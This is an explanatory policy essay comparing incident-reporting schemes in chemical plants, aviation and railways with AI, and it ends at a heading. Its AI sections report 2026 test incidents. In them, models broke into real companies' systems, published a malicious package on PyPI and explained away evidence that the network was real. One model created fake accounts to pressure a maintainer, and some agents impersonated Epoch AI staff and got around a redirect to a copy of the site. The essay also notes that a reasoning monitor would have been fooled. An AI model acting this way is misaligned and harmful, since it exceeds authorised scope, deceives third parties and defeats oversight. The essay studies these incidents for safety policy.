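After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board and an independent panel both recommended that the industry adopt common measures of how well plants contain dangerous materials. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) traces its measures partly to those recommendations. It follows the same scheme as the American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754*, a standard that reached its third edition in August 2021.

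The scheme starts from "loss of primary containment", where "primary" distinguishes the tank or pipe from any basin around it. Even escapes of steam, hot water and compressed air count. Companies then sort events into four tiers.

Tier 1 is for the releases with the greatest consequences. According to API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), a release is Tier 1 if it causes a death, an injury that keeps a worker off work, the hospital admission of an outsider, an official evacuation or order to shelter, or a fire or explosion costing at least $100,000. A release also qualifies if enough material escapes within an hour. For materials that are poisonous to breathe, the outdoor threshold ranges from 5 kg for the most toxic class to 200 kg for the least. The indoor thresholds are a tenth of these amounts because people are closer to the release and have fewer ways out.

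Tier 2 covers lesser releases. A release qualifies if it causes a recordable injury or at least $2,500 in fire damage, or if the amount released is at least a tenth of the Tier 1 threshold for outdoor releases.

Tier 3 covers challenges to the safety systems. Some are releases below the Tier 2 threshold. In others, nothing escapes, such as when a relief valve opens because the pressure is too high or an automatic shutdown stops a reactor. A demand on a safety system counts whether or not the system works. CCPS also includes faults found during inspections, such as an emergency vent pipe completely blocked with iron scale, or a rupture disc, which is supposed to burst under pressure, with its shipping cover still on.

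Tier 4 measures how well people and management systems are doing their work, and it includes no events. The measurements come from audits, field observations and surveys of whether staff carry out tasks correctly every time.

These measures treat different events very differently from the two government rules:

| Event | Seveso III | CSB rule | RP 754 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 t of chlorine escapes outdoors in an hour, nobody hurt | Notify | No report | Tier 1 |
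| A few grams escape, one worker spends two days in hospital and off work | No duty | Report | Tier 1 |
| 1 t escapes in an hour, 150 people leave home for four hours on official orders | Notify | No report | Tier 1 |
| An inspector finds a tank wall dangerously thin, nothing has escaped | No duty | No report | Tier 3 |

The one-hour window excludes some slow leaks. If the 1.3 tonnes escaped evenly over a week, the tank would lose less than 8 kg an hour, which is below the Tier 1 threshold for every class except the most toxic. Annex VI sets no time limit, so the same leak would still exceed the European quantity. If nobody knows how long a release lasted, for instance because a drain valve was open overnight, CCPS tells companies to assume it took an hour.

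Companies submit their Tier 1 and Tier 2 events to API once a year, and API publishes totals for the industry. To compare plants of different sizes, a company divides its number of events by the hours its employees and contractors worked and multiplies by 200,000. A refinery with two Tier 1 events in 1.6 million hours has a rate of 0.25. API chose work hours because companies already have the figure and it has some relevance to harm. It rejected the amount of material a plant processes as a poorer compromise.

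Tiers 3 and 4 are for a company's own use. CCPS considers them too specific to each plant for comparisons between companies. It also warns that a rise in near-miss reports may be a good sign, because it often means staff are noticing and reporting more. The earliest warnings are therefore the least likely to reach anyone outside the company.

In May 2026 a chemical tank at a paper mill in Washington state failed and killed 11 people. Ten months earlier an inspection contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service", according to Scripps News' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). An inspection result outside acceptable limits is a standard Tier 3 event. The finding did not meet the CSB's rule and would not have met the European quantity trigger, because nothing had yet escaped. RP 754 is written for refineries and petrochemical plants,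 though CCPS recommends its own version to paper mills too. Even if the mill had recorded a Tier 3 event, the record would have stayed inside the company and helped only if managers acted on it.

### A trigger that aviation lacks

Aviation's rules also cover events that hurt nobody, but they define those events by type or by the probability of an accident. They have no equivalent of the 1.25-tonne threshold, which makes a release reportable based on the measured amount of the hazardous substance that escaped.

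Part of the reason is that an airliner is dangerous because it is heavy, fast and high up. These conditions are present on every normal flight, and none of them is a release that someone could weigh. The closest equivalent to a release quantity is the distance between two aircraft, which radar can measure and controllers must keep above a minimum. But ICAO's test does not set a distance at which a loss of separation becomes a serious incident.

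Classifying releases by quantity makes the result depend less on luck. The 1.3 tonnes are reportable whether the wind carries them over a field or a school, and an engineer can estimate the amount from the tank's level before anyone knows how many people will be kept in hospital overnight. Under RP 754, even if a spill runs into a basin built to catch it, the company counts the full amount when it decides between Tier 1 and Tier 2, because the first barrier failed. The European aviation score, by contrast, lowers an event's risk value for each barrier that remained.

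Companies also give each Tier 1 event severity points, and they don't count the amount caught by the basin when they do, though a basin would not hold chlorine gas. If a gas has a 25 kg threshold, a release of 1.3 tonnes is 52 times that amount and earns 27 points. The death of a member of the public earns the same number, and the death of one worker earns a third as many. This ranking makes sense only if the points are meant to measure how badly containment failed rather than how much people suffered.

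The method depends on an agreed list of substances and some measure of how dangerous each one is per kilogram. Anyone who wanted a similar trigger for AI would first have to decide what counts as a release and what unit to measure it in. Even for chemicals, the reporting criteria can change. The 2021 editions of the API and CCPS documents moved outdoor spills of strong acids and alkalis from Tier 1 to the lowest category of Tier 2, on the grounds that such spills tend to do less damage than toxic or flammable ones. They also removed moderate acids and alkalis from Tier 2 altogether. CCPS cautions that companies may now report fewer events without releasing any less acid.

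## Where does the system end, and does it include supporting infrastructure?

A rule that counts kilograms of chlorine has to specify which tanks, pipes and vehicles it covers. The system boundary separates what is covered from what isn't. The hard cases are mostly supporting infrastructure, which a system needs to run but which isn't part of its core, such as pipework, air traffic control or an AI test environment. European chemical law covers most of this infrastructure and makes one operator responsible for it. Aviation uses a narrow boundary to define an accident and a wide one for everyday reports. AI has no settled boundary. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributed a set of break-ins mainly to a fault in the test environment, and weeks later found fault with the models as well.

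### The whole location, and one operator

Article 3 of the European Union's Seveso III directive defines an "establishment" as "the whole location under the control of an operator" where dangerous substances are present, "including common or related infrastructures or activities". Within an establishment are "installations", the technical units that produce, use, handle or store the substances. An installation can be above or below ground, and it includes the pipework, machinery, tools, private railway sidings, docks, jetties and warehouses necessary for its operation.

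Suppose the chlorine tank with the corroded valve gets its chlorine by rail. The siding where the wagons wait is part of the installation, because the tank could not operate without deliveries. If a hose splits during unloading at the siding and chlorine escapes, the release counts the same as a leak from the tank. A fire-water main that serves several installations is common infrastructure, so it belongs to the establishment.

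The boundary lies where the operator's control of the site ends, so it depends more on who is responsible than on how dangerous the material is. If the same wagon leaks a kilometre down the public line, the directive does not cover the leak because it excludes transport, even though the chlorine is just as poisonous there. Other laws cover dangerous goods on the railway.

The directive defines the operator as whoever operates or controls the site or, where national law provides for it, whoever holds the decisive power over its technical functioning. Article 5 requires the operator to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, and to be able to prove to the authority at any time that it has done so. An inspector therefore knows whom to ask, even though the site may contain many kinds of equipment and contractors may run some of it.

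Under Seveso III, a substance also counts as present if people could reasonably foresee that it would form when a process went out of control. A warehouse may therefore fall under the directive because of a gas that would form only in a fire.

Article 9 of the directive deals with hazards that cross site boundaries, which it calls "domino effects". The authority must identify groups of sites whose proximity and stocks of dangerous substances could make a major accident more likely or more severe. Their operators must then exchange enough information for each to account for the others' hazards in its safety management and emergency plans. They must also cooperate in informing the public and neighbouring sites that the directive does not cover. The sites remain separate establishments with separate operators, even though a fire at one could spread to another.

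### The boiler at Wynnewood

The process safety management standard of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to a "process" that involves more than a set amount of a highly hazardous chemical. It counts "any group of vessels which are interconnected" as a single process. It also counts separate vessels as a single process if they are located where a highly hazardous chemical could be involved in a potential release.

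On 28 September 2012, a boiler exploded at an oil refinery in Wynnewood, Oklahoma, as workers were trying to restart it after maintenance. Gas had built up in the firebox, and the explosion killed two workers. The boiler made steam for the refinery, and a hospital or laundry could use the same general kind. OSHA nevertheless cited the company under the process safety standard, which requires hazard analyses, written operating procedures and regular inspection of equipment.

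The company argued that the standard did not apply to the boiler. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears disputes over OSHA's citations, disagreed, and the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit upheld its decision in *Scalia v. Wynnewood Refining Co.* (2020). The court held that the text of the definition included the boiler because it was connected to refinery units that the standard plainly covered.

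A good argument for this result is that a refinery can't run without steam, the people who died were refinery workers, and a blast in a boiler house can damage pipes full of hydrocarbons. The argument against it is that almost everything in a refinery is connected to almost everything else, so a test based only on whether a pipe joins two vessels has no obvious limit. A company could end up writing process hazard analyses for equipment with little bearing on a chemical release. Seveso III limits the scope somewhat better, since its test is whether the equipment is *necessary* for the installation. When the operator of a large site must write a safety report, Article 10 directs it to infrastructure "linked to major-accident hazards".

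In the same judgment, the court also had to decide where an organisation ends. The refinery had violations of the standard from before a change of ownership, and the government wanted the new ones treated as repeats, which carry higher penalties. The court agreed with the commission that the company under its new owner was not the same employer, so the refinery's earlier record did not count against it.

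### Two boundaries in the air

Aviation's definition of an accident covers one aircraft on one flight, while European occurrence reporting also covers the control rooms and airports around it. The mid-air collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, shows what each boundary would include.

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at the same height in German airspace controlled from Zurich by the Swiss company Skyguide. The controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before they collided and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's onboard collision-avoidance system instructed its crew to climb, while the Boeing's instructed its crew to descend. The Tupolev crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing crew obeyed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people aboard died, most of them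 children.

An investigation confined to the aircraft would have found two serviceable jets, two working warning systems and one crew that went against an alert. The German investigators did list the crew's action as a cause, but there were also problems on the ground. One controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, a night-time practice that Skyguide's managers had tolerated. Technicians were working on the radar system, and the visual conflict warning was unavailable. The main telephone system was off and the backup had a fault. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their own equipment and tried to ring Zurich, but couldn't get through.

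Those ground faults had harmed nobody before the collision. If the two aircraft had crossed a few minutes apart, there would have been nothing to record under the accident definition, and probably nothing under the definition of a serious incident, since no flight would have come close to an accident. Under the wide boundary, people could still have reported that neighbouring centres were unable to telephone the control centre. A 2014 European regulation now requires controllers and the staff who maintain their equipment to report such failures if they may pose a significant risk.

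The narrow boundary makes accident counts comparable between countries and decades, because investigators everywhere can agree whether somebody died on board. The wide boundary also covers faults in supporting infrastructure, such as a weak telephone line. An industry that used only the narrow boundary would have good statistics, but it would learn about problems in its control rooms only after an accident.

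### What belongs to an AI system

The OECD's 2023 stocktaking argued that AI hazards can lie outside the trained model, for instance in the data or in the lack of human review. The organisation's later definition of an AI incident is similarly broad, covering harm that follows, directly or indirectly, from "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems". "Development" includes tests before release, and "use" means that an incident doesn't require a malfunction. The definition doesn't specify how far an analyst should follow an indirect chain of causes.

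Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, proposed a list of what to look for. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by acting on the world through tools such as a web browser or a bank account. The paper sorts the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups:

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They are the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes inputs and outputs between the model, the user and the tools.
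- Contextual factors belong to the particular job. They include how somebody defined the task, which tools the agent had, and the information it could find.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

Cognitive errors are the easiest to see because they come last in the chain, but they arise from the system and its context. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions. The page is a contextual factor, and the failure to filter what the agent read is a system factor. An operator can deal with the page by blocking it, but a developer has to improve the filter.

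They admit that the groups overlap. For example, a reward function, the formula that scores an agent's behaviour during training, is part of the system but also expresses the task. They advise filing each factor wherever it best points to a remedy. That is sensible for an investigator, but it creates a problem for anyone who later counts the files, because two careful analysts could put the same cause in different groups.

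The framework borrows from the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation uses to classify human error. Two of that system's four levels cover the organisation's general influence and its supervision of staff. None of the framework's three groups for AI agents is named for the organisation. An analyst could stretch "task definition" or "tools" to include bad supervision, but nothing on the list would prompt anyone to look for a manager who was away or two companies that misunderstood each other, both of which turned out to matter in 2026.

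An incident database could draw the boundary of an AI system in at least four places: around the trained model, the model with its tools and instructions, the environment and network in which it runs, or the organisation that deploys or tests it.

### An open network and four break-ins

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. In these tests, a model is given a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. A contractor, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet and neither company knew.

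In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company and obtained credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of live data. This happened in four runs. Each time, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it did not stop for that reason.

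In another exercise, a fictional company's setup guide told new staff to install a software package that did not exist. Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to find money to pay for a number. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

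In the third case, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it determined that the machine was unrelated to the exercise.

A record of the PyPI case would grow as the boundary widened:

| Boundary | What the record would hold |
|---|---|
| The model alone | Mythos 5 explained away signs that the registry was real and published malware |
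| Model, tools and instructions | Also a prompt that wrongly ruled out internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag |
| Test environment and network | Also the open connection, and the setup guide naming a package that anyone could create |
| Testing organisation | Also the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, no full check of internet access before the tests, and no live monitoring of the logs |

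The July report favoured the lower rows. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs a model through a test. It reasoned that the prompt had misled the models into treating real systems as part of the exercise.

In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment and withdrew part of its earlier account, because its staff had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. They now described two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, which favoured any interpretation of the evidence that let the task continue, and recklessness, which was pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

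The best evidence for the change came from replaying the incidents. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the network was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it largely carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw single outputs without the history were much more likely to judge that they came from a real system. By contrast, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so the missing statement of scope explains more of what happened in its case.

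The test environment also contributed to the incidents. Anthropic still believes that they would not have happened on a properly isolated network. They required both the open connection and the models' conduct, much as the collision over Überlingen required both an overstretched control room and a crew that descended against an alert. A report that covered only the connection or only the models' conduct would leave the other cause in place for the next test.

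A British case shows the model's contribution more clearly. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos 5 had attacked people outside one of AISI's tests. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No harm resulted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. This is a single case from a different test, but it means that closing the open connection at Irregular would not have dealt with the whole problem. AISI first reported on the security of its test environment and later published a separate study of the model's behaviour.

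The system boundary also determines which records people search. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. An automated search missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

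One of Anthropic's follow-up tests suggests that the layers are hard to separate even in principle. The company checked whether its monitoring tools would have caught the incidents and found that some would have. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the network was simulated. An engineer who drew the boundary around the model would treat such a monitor as an independent safeguard outside it, but in this case a fault inside the model would have made the monitor fail.

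### A neighbour's website

In October 2026, AI agents tested by the company Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data and benchmarks on AI. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which the agents probed the site and impersonated its staff. They did not access any private data.

Trajectory published a report on the same day, and Neely (2026) summarises both accounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*. Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's live site for benchmark answers that did not exist, tried to inject commands into its database and posed as Epoch employees, using their names and job titles. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the real server's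 IP address and went back twice. A gap in oversight after a manager went on medical leave partly explains the incident.

A record that covered only the model would describe agents that lied and ignored a barrier. Including the instructions would show that the agents had an impossible task and orders never to stop, which pushed them hard towards misconduct. That pressure was presumably intended, since the test was for misalignment. The failure was that the consequences affected somebody else's server, and to explain that, an investigator also needs information about the network and the staffing rota.

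Epoch's position resembles that of a site next to a chemical plant. It had no control over the test, and its own proposals suggest it had no chance to agree to it beforehand. Under Seveso III, the operator of a hazardous site must tell the authority about neighbours that could add to the risk, and neighbouring plants that the authority has linked must share information in advance. According to Neely, Epoch proposed something similar for AI testing, with informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. The proposal leaves Epoch outside Trajectory's system, which seems right, because Trajectory's duty to warn Epoch should not make Epoch answerable for Trajectory's agents.

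### Who answers for a wide system

A wide boundary brings more people into the record, and each of them can blame another. Before the Überlingen mid-air collision, nobody had settled who was responsible for the airspace where it happened. In 2006, a German court held the German state liable to the Tupolev's airline because Germany had never validly handed control of that airspace to Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide.

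American courts have only begun to consider the same question about AI agents. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit had ruled that it is a person, not an agent, who "accesses" a computer under the federal hacking law. It is hard to say which person. For the Irregular tests, the candidates include the staff who wrote the prompt, the engineers who built the network and the managers who approved the arrangement. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That approach is generous, but it depends on the company's goodwill, and another company may not do the same.

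The chemical rule suggests that a reporting scheme could draw the technical boundary widely and still name one operator for each test or deployment to report on everything inside it. The Seveso definition would take some work to apply, because either company could plausibly be the operator. Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt, while Irregular controlled much of how the environment worked. A contract or a rule could settle which company is the operator before the test starts. By September Anthropic had at least claimed control by setting conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking.

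### One fault, several reports

Incidents are also harder to count when the same fault appears in more than one company's disclosures, as the fault at Irregular did. According to The Record, OpenAI also acknowledged that one of its models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration by Irregular and compromised a site that shared its name with the fictional target. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that all the later disclosures refer to the issue Anthropic had made public on 30 July and "are not materially separate incidents".

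The number of incidents depends on what one counts. Anthropic alone reports four, which involved four models and seven test runs. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents came from a different one. The two companies may mean different things, since Irregular's account is mostly about the shared-name case. An incident database that made a new entry for every company's report would overstate the number of faults. If it accepted Irregular's view instead, it would have a single entry for a stolen database and a malicious package on a public registry.

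Aviation reporting allows duplicate reports. A captain and a controller may both have to report the same loss of separation, and the authority can match the reports by time and place. The two reports on Epoch's website are also more useful together, because Epoch could see what reached its server and Trajectory knew what it had told the agents. An AI incident database could give the underlying fault its own identifier, as the software industry does with known security flaws, and link each harmful event to it. An analyst could then count both the single misconfiguration and the several break-ins linked to it.

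This would also keep repeated reports of harmless runs from swamping a database. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July came from six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If every run that could have reached the internet had its own hazard report, an analyst would read about 23,500 reports for each attack, nearly all describing the same few settings.

Incidents can also be grouped too broadly. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, warned clients that three AI testing incidents in the summer of 2026 arose from different control failures, and that lumping them together would lead to the wrong remedy. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape an isolated environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models went through a connection that somebody had left open, and AISI had deliberately given its model internet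 access. "The test environment failed" is arguably true of all three, but the first needs stronger isolation, the second needs a check that no connection has been left open, and the third needs limits on what a model can do once it is online.

### When is a software fault an AI incident?

Leaving a test machine connected to the internet is an ordinary mistake, and companies made it long before they had AI agents. Accidentally giving a fictional company a real company's name is also an ordinary mistake. Irregular ran a background check, but it missed the real company's obscure domain. Irregular now plans to repeat such checks before each run, because someone could register a domain matching the fictional name at any time. It also says that the victim's site lacked several common protections and that most leading models could have exploited it.

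If every fault in supporting infrastructure counted as an AI incident, the category would lose much of its meaning. The contextual factors that Ezell and colleagues list include tools that are temporarily unavailable and programming environments with outdated libraries. In one of their examples, a customer-service agent gives generic advice because a limit on requests keeps it from looking up the order history. An investigator may need to know about the limit, but the case belongs in a national database only if the bad advice hurt someone.

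Seveso's test, whether infrastructure is linked to a major-accident hazard, would exclude most such cases. For AI, the equivalent test would be whether the fault opened a way for the system's behaviour to cause serious harm, or removed something that would have stopped it. The open connection at Irregular passes because very little would have happened with a conventional program on the test machine, but an agent instructed to break into things could use the connection to reach other systems. The reused company name passes for the same reason, while a slow order-history lookup fails.

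Where the system ends depends on what the agent can do, so the boundary will change as agents improve. With a model that could not find a weak password, an open connection would have been a minor maintenance issue. The Wynnewood approach is based only on whether two things are connected, so it would still have included that connection, along with every other open connection in the building.

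## Why do pilots report their own mistakes, and would AI developers?

Even a well-defined reporting rule depends on somebody making the report, and often the only person who knows about a mistake is the one who made it. American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send NASA more than 100,000 reports a year about their own errors and other people's. In return they get confidentiality and a limited exemption from penalties. AI companies have more to fear from lawsuits than from a regulator, and aviation's protections do little against them.

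### Why NASA collects the reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington. The crew misunderstood a clearance, went down too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain and discovered their mistake only after landing. They told United through its new internal reporting programme, and the airline warned all its pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's. NASA's *ASRS*, which makes the case for confidential reporting, traces the idea of a national system to this failure to share the warning.

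The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, but soon realised that pilots would not trust an agency that could punish them. It asked NASA to receive the reports instead, because NASA did research and had no power to regulate anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA still pays for most of it and has promised not to identify the people who submit reports.

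NASA also involved the people who would have to use the system. Committee members from across the aviation community helped design it and argued for it within their unions. NASA credits the system's wide acceptance largely to them.

### How a report loses its name

In *Safe for Whom?* (CircleID, 2026), Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes filing a report after he briefly clipped the corner of some controlled airspace in California. He hadn't heard whether the controller had cleared him to enter, because another radio call drowned out that part of the message. Nothing dramatic followed, but the same confusion could recur in worse conditions.

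NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report like his:

1. The reporter fills in a form online or on paper. The reporter's name and address go on an identification strip at the top.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation able to fix it.
3. Analysts combine reports of the same event into one record, and may telephone the reporter for details.
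4. NASA removes everything that could identify anyone and returns the strip, stamped with the date, to the reporter.
5. Analysts code the reports they have chosen for full analysis and add them to a public database. NASA destroys the originals.

After NASA returns the strip, only the reporter has proof of who wrote the report. Pilots can show it if the FAA learns of the event some other way, and nobody can get the name from NASA because NASA no longer has it. The FAA wrote in 2021 that the system had never had a breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

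NASA had received 2,068,784 ASRS reports by the end of 2023. The average rose from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, or 408 per working day. At that rate, ASRS receives as many reports in one and a half working days as the European chemical database, eMARS, is known to hold from nineteen years. This comparison makes aviation look better than it should, because ASRS accepts even complaints about a confusing taxiway sign. Most ASRS reports never reach the public. AOPA, a pilots' association, said about 7% were in the online database.

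NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. The growth in reports therefore can't show whether flying has become more dangerous or pilots have become more willing to report incidents.

### What the FAA promises

A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use an ASRS report, or anything derived from one, to punish a violation. The FAA may still hear of the violation from another source, such as a controller, and find that the pilot broke the rules. But according to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will impose no fine or licence suspension if four conditions hold:

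- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection. NASA forwards them, names included, to the FAA and to either the NTSB or the Department of Justice.

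This arrangement is narrower than the word "immunity" in NASA's briefing suggests. The FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty, so a pilot it catches can in effect use the waiver only once in five years. The promise also binds only the FAA, so it doesn't stop a passenger from suing or an airline from disciplining its staff.

### Just culture in European law

European law goes further, because it also restrains employers. The 2014 regulation on occurrence reporting builds its protections on "just culture". As the European Union defines the term, front-line staff should not be punished for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but nobody should tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The regulation turns this into three rules, which apply to mandatory and voluntary reports alike:

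- A government must not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach that it knows about only from a report.
- In disciplinary or administrative proceedings, nobody may use a report against its author or anyone it mentions.
- An employer must not penalise staff on the basis of what a report contains.

The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. It also does not cover someone who plainly disregarded an obvious risk and profoundly failed in their professional duty, if this caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. National criminal law takes precedence over the rule on proceedings, and injured third parties can still sue, although a member state may extend the protection to civil and criminal cases. So a prosecution like the one that convicted four Skyguide employees after the Überlingen collision would still be possible.

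Employees who think their company has broken these rules can complain to a body that each member state must name. Each company must also write its own just-culture policy after consulting staff representatives.

The European regulation defines a reporter as a natural person, and the American waiver likewise suits a pilot worried about their licence. Neither protects an airline from lawsuits by its passengers.

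### The railways that stayed out

The Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, began testing a system modelled on ASRS in 2007. An engineer who misses a temporary speed limit can report it to NASA, and usually has three working days to do so. NASA removes the names and passes the report to a team from the railway's management, its unions and the regulator, which looks for the cause and recommends changes. The system excludes injuries, accidents above a set cost, drug or alcohol use and releases of hazardous material.

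By August 2022, only 23 of nearly 800 railways had joined the programme, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. They covered about 27,000 workers, or 23% of those eligible. None of the seven largest freight railways took part. Companies outside the programme told the auditors that they already had similar systems or were concerned about the programme's confidentiality. Members said it had brought them more safety information and a better safety culture. The auditors interviewed only a few companies in each group, so these answers may not be typical.

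Pressure on freight railways to join the reporting system grew after a train derailed in eastern Ohio in February 2023 and released toxic gases. The largest freight railways promised in March to take part, but by August talks had stalled over whether they could still discipline some workers. According to BLET, a union of locomotive engineers, unions and safety experts replied that nobody would use the system if they feared retribution. In January 2024 Norfolk Southern agreed to a trial for about 1,000 workers, which the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) announced as a first step towards wider membership. BNSF also ran a partial trial. Kelley (2025) reported that by August 2025 none of the largest railways had fully joined, and a federal working group set up to negotiate their entry had disbanded. The companies called the programme cumbersome and no better than their internal processes.

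The railway copy stalled partly because more parties had to give something up. The FAA controls pilots' licences, so it could by itself offer every pilot in the country relief from penalties. Railway workers also fear punishment by their employers, so each railway has to sign an agreement with the regulator and any unions, and give up some of its power to discipline.

Airlines have shown that agreements of this kind can work. Many run internal reporting programmes under a deal between the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA, and most of those programmes share their data with ASRS. But AI companies start from a weaker position than the railways did, because their engineers have no licence that a regulator could agree not to suspend and no comparable unions to bargain for them.

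### Why an AI company might keep quiet

McGregor blames much of the companies' silence on liability, which is a growing worry for them. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the result. McGregor argues that courts are beginning to treat software as a product that can be defective, which makes it riskier to keep a candid record of harm. Many companies instead collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

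He advises companies to record incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements, without adding to their liability. This could make each company's products safer, but it would leave the industry roughly where the airlines were in 1974, when United had warned its own pilots of a danger that TWA's pilots knew nothing about.

Removing names from incident reports would protect an AI company less than it protects a pilot. Thousands of pilots might have strayed into the same airspace, but few companies build leading models, so a useful description of how an agent broke into a server could reveal whose agent it was.

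Competition also discourages companies from reporting. In its case for confidential reporting, NASA warns that an organisation running its own system may suppress information that puts it at a disadvantage. Airlines compete too, but a pilot can report to NASA without asking the airline. Most AI proposals leave the decision to the company, even though reporting would help its rivals learn from its mistakes and could drive customers away.

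In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Flores also objected that controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot reports anything, whereas an AI overseer that relies on companies to volunteer evidence sees only what they report. That weakens the incentive to report, because protection from a penalty matters little to someone who doesn't expect to be caught. AISI reported one of the 2026 incidents itself, and Hugging Face detected OpenAI's intrusion on its own systems, so Flores goes too far in saying that the public knew nothing about the incidents until the AI companies chose to speak. But a break-in has a victim who may notice it, whereas if an agent finds an open connection during a test and does not use it, probably only the developer could ever know.

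Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 also weaken the claim that AI companies never report their mistakes. The company published an account of its four break-ins and later corrected it. But it did so voluntarily, and a system that relies on voluntary reports will get the least information from the companies least willing to report.

### Would the FAA's bargain work for AI?

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a report made under set conditions will not be used against the reporter. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, recommends pilot schemes to encourage early and candid reports. Lawmakers could start from the FAA's conditions, but these fit a pilot's slip much better than they fit the break-ins during Anthropic's tests at Irregular:

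| FAA condition | Accascina's airspace error | Anthropic's break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent | Yes, he misheard a clearance | Staff did not know the network was open, but the models attacked deliberately |
| No crime, accident or incompetence | Yes | Doubtful, since breaking into a computer can be a crime |
| No violation in five years | Presumably | No comparable enforcement record exists |
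| Reported within ten days of when the reporter knew or should have known | Yes, he filed promptly | Doubtful, since staff found one January break-in only in August |

A safe harbour that covered these break-ins would have to forgive conduct that the FAA does not. Flores thought it would be hard to persuade lawmakers to create one after a summer of such disclosures, and Accascina conceded that this was a very good point.

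A narrower version would protect the report but leave the conduct open to challenge, as US law does with NTSB reports. Similar protection for AI reports would address part of McGregor's worry without excusing any harm, but a court could still order the company to hand over its logs and internal messages.

### A shared exchange without a NASA

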